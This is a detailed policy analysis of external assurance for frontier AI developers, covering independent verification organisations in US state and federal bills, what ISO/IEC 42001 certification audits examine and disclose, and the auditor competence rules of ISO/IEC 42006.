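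Some of this reasoning counts more heavily against a frontier scheme, because a developer could replace a model before a year-long certification process finished. The worry about breadth counts less, because a scheme for a handful of developers and a short list of severe risks could have far more specific requirements than one for the whole assurance market.

The department's main follow-up was to convene a consortium in June 2026 to lay the groundwork for a profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it, and BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute among the founding members. The consortium has a year to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map the information that assurance providers need from their clients. According to *One year on* (2026),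 a programme by the industry association techUK for a meeting that September, all three tasks were still in progress and the sector had no agreed competency framework.

None of this work is specifically about catastrophic risk, and the founding members include neither the government's AI Security Institute nor a firm that tests frontier models. The department's promise of £11 million for new methods of assuring highly capable AI is more relevant to that risk, as is NPL's Centre for AI Measurement, which techUK expects to help produce comparable benchmarks and metrics. A testing laboratory would need these before it could report a score that another laboratory could reproduce.

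### Independent verification organisations

Under Fathom's proposal, government would set the safety outcomes, licensed organisations would compete to verify that AI systems achieve them, and companies would volunteer for verification in return for a trusted mark and some legal clarity. Developers would no longer write the standard or assess themselves against it. Since they would still choose among competing verifiers, the rigour of verification would depend heavily on how strictly the government licenses those verifiers.

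In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which Fathom sponsored, began as a strong version of the idea. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the bill's successive texts. In the earliest, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications. Each body would have needed a plan that ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", covering biological and nuclear threats, cybersecurity, and models that act autonomously or escape. A developer with a certified model would have had a rebuttable presumption in court that it had taken reasonable care.

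Legislators dropped the presumption and moved the work to a proposed state commission. At one stage, the commission was to write minimum standards tied to existing law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said IVOs would be "effectively super-auditors" qualified to judge the higher level. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two-level standard.

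Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an IVO. Applicants must demonstrate their competence and propose the benchmarks and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether their staff have enough technical expertise and whether they are free of control by the companies they assess. A company may pay an IVO market rates for an assessment, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, which must address misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

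Developers do not have to hire one. The senator's press release, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary and flexible. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit against a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The criteria refer to a model "in operation", and it is unclear whether this includes a model that a developer uses only internally.

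A companion law, AB 1405, requires anyone who carries out a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 to join a state register, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and implement a safety framework, so an audit of the related controls would probably count. Certification bodies that wanted such work would have to register, whatever accreditation they held. SB 813 does give them an opportunity to take part, because the agency must align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable and may accept audits that companies commissioned for similar purposes.

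Other states have chosen trials or studies. In May 2026 Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a pilot with up to five IVOs, to be evaluated by a university institute. Fathom reports that a verified company would gain evidentiary support in private lawsuits under the bill. Virginia legislators first proposed that a state agency license IVOs, then settled for a feasibility study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) set a deadline of 1 November 2026 and required the commission to consider whether measurable indicators of risk were available.

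The federal proposal is aimed most directly at catastrophic risk. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests frontier models, would license IVOs. The bill they introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, instead gives the licensing to an under secretary of commerce, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office.

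According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the July bill provides for annual independent audits of whether large developers comply with their own frameworks, and for continuing assessments by IVOs of whether very large developers' frameworks adequately mitigate catastrophic risk. Homewood and colleagues drew the same distinction between compliance and adequacy. PolicyRisk puts the threshold for a very large developer at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so IVOs would assess only a few companies. The bill had not become law by early December 2026, when Transformer reported on a revised version in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

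### The least a scheme would need

None of these laws and bills is a working scheme yet. A scheme for the biological-weapons claim would need at least four things, whether an accreditation body or a government ran it.

A new scheme would need criteria that a developer could fail. A usable criterion would name the capability, require tests on a version of the model without safeguards, set the margin by which the result must fall below the threshold, and state which changes to the model require new tests. With a vaguer criterion, such as "The company evaluates biological risk", two competent assessors could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

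A competence annex would set out who may do the work. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a year of AI-related work, which an assessor could complete without ever testing a model for dangerous capabilities. The annex could require technical assessors to have direct experience of drawing out a model's hidden abilities, and require a biologist who can tell whether a model's answer is harmless or would help someone make a weapon. Following the Turing research, it could set a separate competence profile for governance assessors. The team leader would need some technical and some governance knowledge.

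The contract would have to set the terms of access before the assessors arrived. The UK government describes a range from documents alone to full access to a system's inner workings, and AVERI's existing assurance levels could serve as a scale. For this claim, the assessors would need the full test records, including runs the company left out of its report, and a list of models in internal use. Secrecy need not prevent such access, because Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, protected computing environments in which outsiders can evaluate a model without taking away its secrets. If a company refused access, the scheme could follow ISO/IEC 42006 and delay the audit.

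The last requirement is that somebody at the accreditation body or licensing agency can watch a biological evaluation and recognise a poor one. Few people can do this, and developers, testing firms and government institutes all want to hire them. CAISI might have had such people on its own staff, which is an argument for the June version of the federal proposal. California's agency will rely on working groups, which by law must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know the subject, but their employers have an interest in how demanding the criteria are.

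### Whether anyone can write the criteria

Opponents argue that such schemes would accredit auditors before there is a standard to audit against. Nobody has agreed how much catastrophic risk is acceptable or which test results show that a model stays within that limit, so an accredited verdict could make a guess look like a measurement. Business groups made a broader form of this argument in California. The Business Software Alliance objected that national and international AI standards were still developing, Xinhua reports. According to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal, a witness for the state's Chamber of Commerce called the auditor register premature because objective standards were lacking, and warned that it would "breed distrust". These groups represent companies that might have to pay for audits, but the British government, which wants the assurance market to grow, raised much the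 same concern about certifying processes. The history of SB 813 also supports their argument. The requirement to ensure "acceptable" mitigation was dropped before the final law, and the state must now find criteria for the assessors before anyone has settled the criteria for the models.

Much of the useful work can start without agreement on how much risk is acceptable. An assessor can establish whether the company ran the tests it described, whether those tests could detect the danger, and whether the result fell below the stated threshold. The assessor can also report what the threshold is, who chose it and how it compares with those of other developers, so that readers could see if it was lax. The criteria could become stricter as the evidence improved.

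This reply is convincing for a verification statement or an inspection report, which can set out its limits. It is weaker for a seal of approval, because the public will take a seal to mean "safe", and weaker still where verification helps a company in court. A developer could choose a lenient threshold, have an IVO truthfully confirm that its model was below it, and cite the result in its defence. A scheme that starts before anyone has agreed on acceptable risk should therefore issue findings without awarding a seal.

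Someone must still set the threshold for acceptable risk, and technical skill alone does not entitle an auditor to decide how much danger the public should bear. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed a letter with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others, asking Senate leaders for binding safety standards set by government, "not AI companies", and for mandatory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have partly met these requests by having the under secretary issue rules on what a developer's framework must contain, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). Transformer reports that the revised version would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Any IVOs licensed under it would have to decide for themselves what counts as adequate.

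## What an ISO/IEC 42001 audit examines and what the certificate states

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor seldom has to decide how much protection against a catastrophe is enough, because the client supplies much of what it is assessed against. NABCB's checklist shows how this follows from the rules on scope, criteria and objectives.

### Scope, criteria and objectives

The client proposes the scope but may not leave out significant processes or risks of the AI system. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires at least one statement of applicability for each scope. The certification body must ensure that the client's risk assessment "adequately reflects its activities" up to the boundaries of the scope.

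What the audit covers depends on which AI system the client names. If a developer sought a certificate for the chatbot it sells to businesses, the auditors would have to cover every significant risk of the chatbot, but a more capable model that only the company's researchers use could fall outside the audit. If the scope were the development of all its models, the developer could not leave that model out. Narrow scopes are legitimate, and AWS began with four named services.

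Auditors compare the company with a set of criteria. The main one is ISO/IEC 42001, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 adds the processes and documents that the company has developed for its own management system. If a developer has made its frontier safety framework part of its AIMS, the framework becomes a criterion, and an auditor can cite a breach of it. The certification body may also extend the criteria to controls beyond those in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it could agree with a developer to audit against a published set of safeguards against biological misuse, though neither standard requires this.

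Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the audit's objectives are to determine whether the management system meets the criteria, whether it enables the client to meet its legal and contractual duties, and whether the client can reasonably expect to achieve its own objectives. According to a note in the standard, this is "not a legal compliance audit". California, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish and implement a safety framework. An auditor there would ask how the company ensures that it complies, but would not certify that it has complied.

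ISO/IEC 42006 adds three audit objectives. The auditors must determine whether the AIMS is effective, ensure that the client has used its risk assessment to identify the necessary controls, and determine that the client has achieved the objectives it set for the AIMS. The third is stricter than the general rule, which requires only that the client can reasonably expect to achieve its objectives. How much it requires in practice depends on the objectives the client wrote. An objective such as "We test every model for biological risk before release" is easy to check against records. "Our models do not make a biological attack more likely" is a far better objective, but no auditor could establish from interviews and documents that a company had achieved it.

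The auditors use what they learn in stage 1, including how the client handles regional laws and regulations, to choose evidence for stage 2. At a frontier developer, they might read the framework, ask for a list of the past year's model releases and pick three. In stage 2, they would follow each one from the first test to the release decision.

### A biological-weapons threshold under audit

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to strengthen safeguards once a model can guide a person with no scientific training through the whole process of making a biological weapon. A biosecurity specialist might object that this threshold is much too high, because a model would be dangerous once it could give crucial help to a trained biologist, long before it could do the same for a novice. The developer also commits to testing each new model before release and to having a safety committee decide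 whether the model has crossed the threshold and record its reasons. The whole framework is within the scope of the certificate.

| What the auditors find | What they could cite | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The company released a model without the biological evaluation | The framework's rule on testing | Nonconformity |
| The committee made a decision but kept no record of it | The framework's rule on records | Nonconformity |
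| A model crossed the threshold and the company released it without the stronger safeguards | The framework's main commitment | Nonconformity, almost certainly major |
| The risk assessment omits biological misuse | ISO/IEC 42001's requirements on risk assessment | Nonconformity |
| The risk assessment rates biological misuse as serious, but the company has no control for it | ISO/IEC 42001's requirements on choosing controls | Nonconformity |
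| The company ran its evaluation, but the test was too weak to reveal the capability | The framework, if it promises a test that works | Depends on the wording, and on whether an auditor notices |
| The threshold is too high | No specific requirement | Probably no nonconformity |

The first and last rows differ because a nonconformity requires evidence that the company breached a specific requirement. For the skipped evaluation, that evidence is a release date and an empty test archive, which any competent auditor could find. A single lapse that the company had already caught and corrected might count as minor, but repeated lapses would probably be major and delay the certificate.

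These findings are useful because a developer racing a competitor to release a model has good reason to shorten its tests, and an outside auditor who returns every year makes that harder to hide. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids auditors from recording a nonconformity as an "opportunity for improvement", a milder finding that does not require correction.

The auditor could record a nonconformity against the threshold itself only if a lower threshold were required. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable, and the framework sets the threshold at its current level.

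The company could even raise the threshold shortly before releasing a new model because the model would have crossed the old threshold. An auditor would check whether the right person had approved the change, whether the company had updated its risk assessment and, if the change was major, whether it had informed the certification body. If the paperwork was in order, the change would probably conform, though someone worried about catastrophic risk might consider it the most alarming thing the company did all year.

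### How far the clause on necessary controls reaches

Supporters of certification could reply that this example understates what auditors may do. ISO/IEC 42006 requires them to ensure that the client has identified the *necessary* controls. Auditors cannot judge which controls are necessary, or whether a management system is effective, without looking at substance.

An auditor can object to a company's risk threshold when it contradicts the company's own risk assessment. For example, a developer's assessment might name a trained biologist with a few helpers as the most likely attacker, while its threshold concerns only novices. The auditor can see, without judging the biology, that the threshold misses the danger the company considers greatest. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires audit teams to point out inconsistencies between a client's policy, objectives and targets. Because the clause on necessary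 controls binds the certification body, the auditor would have to base the nonconformity on the client's corresponding duty under ISO/IEC 42001 to choose controls that treat its risks. The company would then have to bring the threshold and the risk assessment into line.

The reply is weaker when the company is consistent, because the clause makes the client's risk assessment the basis for deciding which controls are necessary. If the assessment concludes that only a complete guide for novices would pose a serious danger, the high threshold follows from it, and an auditor who disagreed would have to challenge the assessment. An assessment that ignored biological misuse would clearly fail to reflect the company's activities. An assessment that discussed the subject at length but reached a complacent conclusion would be much harder to fault, since the auditor would need evidence that the conclusion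 was wrong and enough expertise to recognise that evidence.

Two developers with sound assessments could both conform to ISO/IEC 42001 and set different thresholds. They could agree exactly on how much a model would help an attacker, but one might be willing to accept more risk.

If an auditor were still worried about the threshold, the team could note it as an opportunity for improvement, but it could not recommend a specific lower one, and the client could leave the threshold unchanged. If the client disputed a finding, the team would record the disagreement and refer it to the certification body. If the evidence suggested an immediate and significant risk, for example to safety, the team leader would have to report it to the client and, if possible, to the certification body. They could then change or end the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not require the team leader to warn a government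 or the public.

The clause therefore lets auditors challenge omissions and contradictions, but it rarely lets them challenge the level of risk a company has chosen. Auditors can use it most effectively when a developer has written a candid risk assessment and ambitious objectives, so a developer that wants an easy audit has some reason to avoid both.

### What the client may withhold

Formally, auditors have wide access. A certification body must require its clients to let auditors examine documents and have access to all relevant processes, areas, records and staff. A client may withhold confidential or sensitive material only if it declares the material in advance and the certification body decides it can conduct the audit without it.

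The examples in ISO/IEC 42006 include source code, raw data, and records on the design and effectiveness of controls. An auditor can often manage without source code, but records of whether the controls work are much closer to the purpose of the audit. A certification body without them would need very good substitutes.

In the biological-weapons example, the developer might refuse to show the transcripts of its evaluation because they contain dangerous information. The certification body could reasonably proceed without them, because the test log would show that the evaluation took place, a summary would give the result, and the committee's minutes would record the decision. A specialist who wanted to know whether the evaluation could have revealed a dangerous capability would need the transcripts and probably the model. The access an audit needs thus depends on what it is meant to establish,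 and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can establish conformity with fairly little.

The rule also relies on the client's honesty, since the certification body cannot consider the absence of material it doesn't know exists. The clause contains no test for when an audit without the material is adequate, and the certificate does not have to list what the client withheld. The audit report must mention any unresolved issues, which might include withheld material, but few outsiders see the report.

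The client and certification body must agree on safeguards for trade secrets and sensitive information. These could give auditors more access, for example by letting them read transcripts in a secure room without copying them. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, regulators may also observe an audit if the client and certification body agree. A government institute that tests frontier models could in principle send an observer.

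Some developers already give specialists deeper access outside the certification system. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for a secure on-site environment, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. These assessors can examine matters that a certification auditor normally would not, but no accreditation body supervises their work.

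### What the public sees

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certificate lists the client and its location, the standard, the scope, the certification body and the relevant dates. ISO/IEC 42006 adds the version of the statement of applicability and a statement that the certificate "does not authorize the labelling of products, processes and services".

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the software company Automation Anywhere, is a typical example. It covers the management system behind the company's AI-based automation products, including those that use its own models and those that use outside suppliers' language models. It lists the company's roles as AI provider and AI user, cites version 1.2 of the statement of applicability, and is valid from October 2025 to October 2028. A second page lists the departments within the scope. According to the small print, the certificate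 "shall in no way imply" that the company's products, processes or services are certified. The certificate omits the risks the company identified, the controls it excluded, the length of the audit and the auditors' findings.

Some certification bodies disclaim more. EY CertifyPoint's ISO 9001 *Certificate* for Google's quality management system, which does not concern AI, states that because of the limits of sampling it is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the organisation.

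The ban on product labels follows from an older rule in ISO/IEC 17021-1. A client may not put the certification body's mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that people might take as approval of the product. The certification body may not allow its mark on laboratory test reports either, so a developer probably could not print it on the published results of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Material accompanying a product may still state that the developer has a certified management system, if the statement names the standard and the certification body and does not imply that the product is certified.

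Companies do not always keep to that distinction in their publicity. Microsoft announced that Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot "are validated by an independent third party". Google Cloud describes its Gemini app as "certified as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 compliant". Readers could easily take either phrase as a judgment of the product itself. A certification body must act on misleading references to its certificates, and its options range from requesting a correction to withdrawing the certificate and taking legal action. It also checks how a company refers to its certification at every surveillance audit.

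An outsider would learn much more from the audit report, which contains the findings, a summary of the evidence that the system conforms and is effective, any unresolved issues, and a conclusion on whether the scope was appropriate. But the certification body must keep what it learns about a client confidential unless the client has made it public or the certification body has told the client in advance that it will publish it. The certification body needs the client's written consent to disclose anything else, unless the law or a contract, such as the one with its accreditation body, requires the disclosure. Anyone can ask whether a certificate is valid and what it covers, although the client can have this information restricted in exceptional cases, for instance for security. If somebody complains about a certified company, the certification body, the company and the complainant decide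 together whether to make the outcome public.

The client can choose to disclose more. Microsoft makes both the certificate and the audit report for 365 Copilot available on its Service Trust Portal (Bell, 2025, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*). A frontier developer could publish its own audit report with the dangerous details removed, and a regulator or large customer could rely on the certificate only if the report is published.

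### The certificates AI companies hold

Google Cloud announced an accredited certificate in December 2024 (Manfra, 2024), a month after AWS. Anthropic followed in January 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), and Microsoft in March with a certificate for 365 Copilot. All four companies were certified before ISO/IEC 42006 was published.

| Company | What the company says the certificate covers | Certification body | Accreditation body |
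|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its AI management system | Schellman | ANAB |
| AWS | At first Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe | Schellman | ANAB |
| Microsoft | 365 Copilot and 365 Copilot Chat | Mastermind | International Accreditation Service (IAS) |
| Microsoft | Azure AI Foundry Models, including OpenAI models, and Security Copilot | Mastermind | IAS |
| Google Cloud | Google Cloud Platform, Workspace and the Gemini app | Named in the IAF CertSearch database | Named in the IAF CertSearch database |

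Gauthier and Leist report in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that IBM has a certificate for the management system behind its Granite language models.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed information security and privacy certificates for its business products but not ISO/IEC 42001. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page now displays an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge and describes a management system covering the company's consumer and business "products and models" and its roles as both producer and provider of AI. OpenAI most likely obtained the certificate after July, although the earlier list may have left it out. The page does not name the certification body or an accreditation body, so readers cannot tell from it whether the certificate is accredited. If the description matches the certificate,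 the scope is unusually wide, because it includes models and the work of producing them.

Most of the other scopes follow the products a company sells. Microsoft's certificate for Azure covers its handling of the OpenAI models it offers there, but presumably not OpenAI's decisions about whether those models were safe to release. Customers cannot rely on the certificate for their own governance. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* tells customers who want certification to hire an assessor for their own controls and processes.

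Anthropic's certificate is the most interesting for catastrophic risk because the company describes it most broadly. In its announcement, Anthropic calls the certificate independent validation of "a comprehensive framework to identify, assess and mitigate potential risks", including testing to verify that systems behave as intended. It says the certificate builds on earlier work such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier safety framework. On its page of voluntary commitments, Anthropic presents its certifications as validation of its "risk frameworks".

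Anthropic's announcement does not state whether Schellman audited the Responsible Scaling Policy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public register entry, gives a date and a description of the standard but no scope or findings. Even if the policy was within the scope, the certificate would not mean that the auditors approved of the policy's thresholds.

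In a commentary for CEPA, a policy research centre, Anda Bologa calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark" but warns that a certificate does not rule out misuse of Claude. She thinks it is valuable to nervous corporate customers as evidence that an outside auditor has examined how a company manages AI. This is a fair account of what those customers are buying, since few of them ask about risks such as biological weapons.

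### Why Europe wrote a separate standard

Article 17 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. Although ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC wrote a new standard, known in draft as prEN 18286, to turn this obligation into auditable requirements.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the draft was approved in June 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it as EN 18286:2026 on 12 July, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October after a European Commission decision. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

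A company using ISO/IEC 42001 sets its own objectives, and Google Cloud says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A company could therefore run an excellent management system whose objectives fall short of the law. EN 18286 instead starts from legal obligations. When the draft went out for comment, Adam Leon Smith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the standard's title means compliance. Bologa describes the two standards as overlapping but not interchangeable. She expects companies to adopt both, which large ones can afford but small suppliers may struggle to do.

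An assessor using EN 18286 can therefore hold a company to a requirement that the company did not choose, which the auditor in the biological-weapons example could not do. But the standard would not have helped with that threshold. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) recommends the standard particularly to providers of high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used in recruitment and credit scoring. The Act covers the most capable general-purpose models in separate provisions.

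A legislature or standards body that wanted auditors to judge a biological-weapons threshold would have to write a requirement for one. Certification bodies could then audit against it without a revision of ISO/IEC 42006, which already allows audits against other documents and additional controls.

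## Auditor competence under ISO/IEC 42006

A certification body would need people who could recognise a weak biological evaluation or a risk assessment that understates the danger in order to judge a frontier developer's catastrophic-risk governance. Clause 7.1 of ISO/IEC 42006 lists what a certification body's staff must know, and clause 7.2 sets the education and experience they need before they can audit. BSI advertises these rules as "clear competency frameworks", and the list of subjects is clear, but the certification body decides how well its auditors must know each one.

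According to NABCB's checklist, the certification body must define the "criteria and depth" of knowledge for each job in the certification process. Two certification bodies might both comply even if one expects its auditors to have built machine-learning systems and the other expects them only to have taken a course. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) also requires certification bodies to write their own competence criteria, which must cover technical, legal and regulatory developments relevant to the client. The accreditation body then assesses whether those criteria are adequate.

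### Individual and collective knowledge

According to a note in ISO/IEC 42006, one person may not have all the competence an audit needs. Clause 7.1 therefore requires every auditor to know certain subjects, while for others one knowledgeable team member is enough.

| Subject | Every auditor | The team collectively |
|---|---|---|
| AI | General concepts and terms; the life cycle of an AI system; tools and techniques for managing AI | Algorithms, machine-learning methods and data science; software development |
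| Standards | ISO/IEC 42001 and any other document or scheme used in the audit | Every control in Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 and how companies implement it |
| Auditing | Audit principles; management systems; how to monitor and evaluate an AIMS | Skills shown through experience of applying this knowledge |
| Risk | Common risks in the client's line of business | Risk management; risk and impact assessment; data quality; bias; information security where applicable |
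| Law | Not required individually | Legal obligations that apply to AI |
| The client | Terms, technologies and practices of its sector; who is responsible for AI | Technical aspects of the audited activity; effects of the client's structure and outsourcing; its industry's good practice on trustworthy AI |
| Incidents | Not required individually | Tracing signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant part of the AIMS |

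An auditor working alone would need everything in both columns. In a team of four, three auditors could know AI only in general terms if the fourth understood machine-learning methods. This is a sensible way to staff an audit, but the team depends on one person for its most technical judgements, and the others may be unable to tell when that person is wrong.

Clause 7.1 comes closest to addressing severe harm in its requirement on incidents. If a developer learned that somebody had used its chatbot to plan a poisoning, the auditors would need the skill to trace the report back through the management system, perhaps to a risk assessment that overlooked poisons or a complaint that nobody read. They could use the same skill on a near miss. But the method starts from signs that something has already gone wrong, and governance of catastrophic risk has to work before the first incident.

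### Entry requirements for auditors

Clause 7.2 sets minimum requirements for each auditor:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level
- four or more years of full-time practical work in data protection or information technology, and a year or more of work on AI
- at least 24 hours of training that included AIMS audits and audit management
- at least ten audit days, or three complete management-system audits, within the last five years
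- continuing professional development that keeps the auditor's knowledge of AI systems and auditing current.

The year of AI-related work could be spent training language models or maintaining a retailer's recommendation software. The earlier audits need not involve AI, since experience with ISO 9001 or ISO/IEC 27001 counts. They must include at least one initial certification or recertification audit and at least one surveillance audit. A more experienced auditor must supervise and evaluate the new auditor's work. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a competent evaluator must also watch a new auditor at work, and the certification body must keep monitoring each auditor's performance afterward.

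The certification body must be able to show how each auditor acquired the necessary knowledge, including through recognised AIMS qualifications. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* describes one such qualification. PECB certifies individual professionals, and it reports that UKAS accredited its lead auditor credential in August 2026 (PECB, 2026). Candidates need five years of professional experience, including two in AI management, and 300 hours of audit work, which in some respects exceeds what ISO/IEC 42006 requires.

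The exam has 80 multiple-choice questions. Twelve cover the fundamentals of AI and AI management systems, including machine learning, neural networks and the family of ISO standards. Another eight cover the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001, and the remaining sixty are about auditing. The pass mark is 70 per cent, or 56 correct answers, so a candidate could get all twelve questions on fundamentals wrong and still pass. The exam is a reasonable test of whether somebody can run an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but the published syllabus does not cover dangerous capabilities or how to test for them.

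AIQI Consortium's free *ISO/IEC 42006 Course*, which UKAS hosts, teaches the standard's rules on competence, impartiality and audit time to certification bodies, accreditation assessors and the companies they deal with. It could make audits more consistent, but participants would have to learn about frontier models elsewhere.

### Team leaders and the transition rule

A team leader must meet all the requirements for auditors and must have taken an active part, as an auditor, in every stage of at least three management-system audits. These stages include initial scoping and planning, reviewing documents, examining the client's risk assessment and how it was put into practice, and formal reporting. An AIMS auditor who had already conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits must have supervised the leader in these audits.

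Few people could have met that last condition when ISO/IEC 42006 came out, because ISO/IEC 42001 itself was less than two years old. A transition rule therefore allows participation in three ISO/IEC 27001 audits, which concern information security, to replace participation in three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The rule applies for "up to two years after the year of publication". ISO published the standard in July 2025, so the rule most naturally runs until 31 December 2027, although a stricter reader might count from the publication date and end it in July 2027.

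Until then, someone who has never taken part in an ISO/IEC 42001 audit can lead one at a frontier developer. They would still need the year of AI-related work and the knowledge that clause 7.1 requires of every auditor. Experience in information security is also useful at a company with valuable model weights. But a certificate issued after such an audit in December 2027 could remain valid until December 2030.

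### Technical areas

Auditors who know AI in general may know little about a particular client's technology. The certification body must also define the knowledge and skills needed for the technical areas within the scope of the client's AIMS. A technical area can be a field of AI (such as computer vision or natural language processing), an application (such as fraud detection or healthcare), or a combination of the two. For example, a team with experience of fraud detection in banks would not automatically be competent to audit a maker of automated vehicles.

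The examples fit a frontier developer poorly. Its main product might fall under natural language processing, but that area also covers translation tools and complaint-sorting software, and an auditor could know those well without having seen a model that can plan a cyberattack. Classifying by application is no easier, because customers use a general-purpose model for many things, such as programming, medical questions and laboratory work. A certification body could define a narrower area, such as large general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities, but the rules contain no instruction to do so.

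Accreditation bodies could impose finer divisions, but NABCB has decided not to divide its AIMS accreditation into sectors. A certification body therefore does not need separate approval from NABCB before moving from certifying retailers to certifying frontier developers, though it must still establish that it is competent for each new client.

### Reviewers and decision-makers

People who review audit reports or handle appeals must meet the same entry requirements as auditors. They also need the knowledge that an audit team may hold collectively, including machine-learning methods and risk management.

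A note relaxes the requirements for the person who makes the certification decision, as long as a different employee reviews the report. The decision-maker then needs university-level education but none of the work experience, training or audit experience required of auditors. ISO/IEC 17021-1 still requires this person to understand the standard and be able to evaluate audit results. The arrangement is defensible if the review is good. But if the reviewer and the audit team disagreed about whether a dangerous-capability test was adequate, the decision-maker might be the person least able to follow the argument.

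The lighter requirements for the person who selects the audit team matter more. Before the audit, this person reviews the application for the certification body and decides what competence the team needs. They must know ISO/IEC 42001, the law on AI, general AI concepts, and the terms and risks of the client's sector. Clause 7.1 does not require them to know machine-learning methods, risk management or impact assessment. When choosing a team to audit a frontier developer, they might include an auditor with experience of language models but overlook the need for a biologist.

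The certification body has a second chance to notice the gap after stage 1, when it must confirm that the stage 2 team is competent. But the auditor who led stage 1 may give that confirmation if the certification body considers this appropriate. An auditor who did not notice during stage 1 that the team lacked a biologist is unlikely to notice then.

### Evidence that training and experience matter

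These rules matter because auditors differ in the problems they find. The best evidence of this comes from factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors checked whether suppliers followed codes of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. Every factory had at least two audits, so the researchers could compare what different teams found at the same place. They also adjusted for the year, team size and other differences between audits.

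The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Each additional course in auditing skills taken by the best-trained member of the team was associated with 0.14 more violations, or about one more for every seven courses. These courses covered skills such as interpreting national labour laws and spotting manipulated payrolls. The predicted number of violations also rose with experience, from 6.1 when the longest-serving member had two years at the company to 6.7 at six years, and then levelled off.

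Teams that included someone with a graduate degree did not find significantly more violations. Nearly all the auditors had a bachelor's degree, so the study cannot show whether a university education helps. Training in the rules of a particular certification scheme also made no significant difference.

The results on training are less robust than those on experience. When Short and colleagues included only audits by two or more people, or excluded each factory's first audit in the sample, the estimated effect of training shrank by roughly 40 per cent and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of experience persisted in both cases. The company told the researchers that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, which makes it less likely that it sent its best auditors to the worst factories. The researchers found no sign of such a bias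 in further statistical checks, but they could not rule out other hidden differences. A count of violations also does not show how serious they were.

Audit teams also found 4 per cent fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before, and 8 per cent fewer when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the buyer. The difference associated with payment was about as large as the difference associated with four training courses. All-female teams found 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams found 7 per cent more than all-male teams.

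Factory auditors mostly look for known faults, such as a blocked fire exit, and mark each one as present or absent. It is unclear how far the findings apply to AI, but they suggest that practice in finding particular problems matters more than general credentials. ISO/IEC 42006 requires only ten audit days of practice, whereas factory auditors kept improving for years. Its 24 hours of training may be closer to the scheme training that had no measurable effect than to the courses in detection.

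### The skills needed to judge catastrophic-risk governance

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) describes in detail how companies should manage severe AI risk. It covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk, and the European Commission says it is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. An outsider would need to understand the same practices to judge whether a company had carried them out well.

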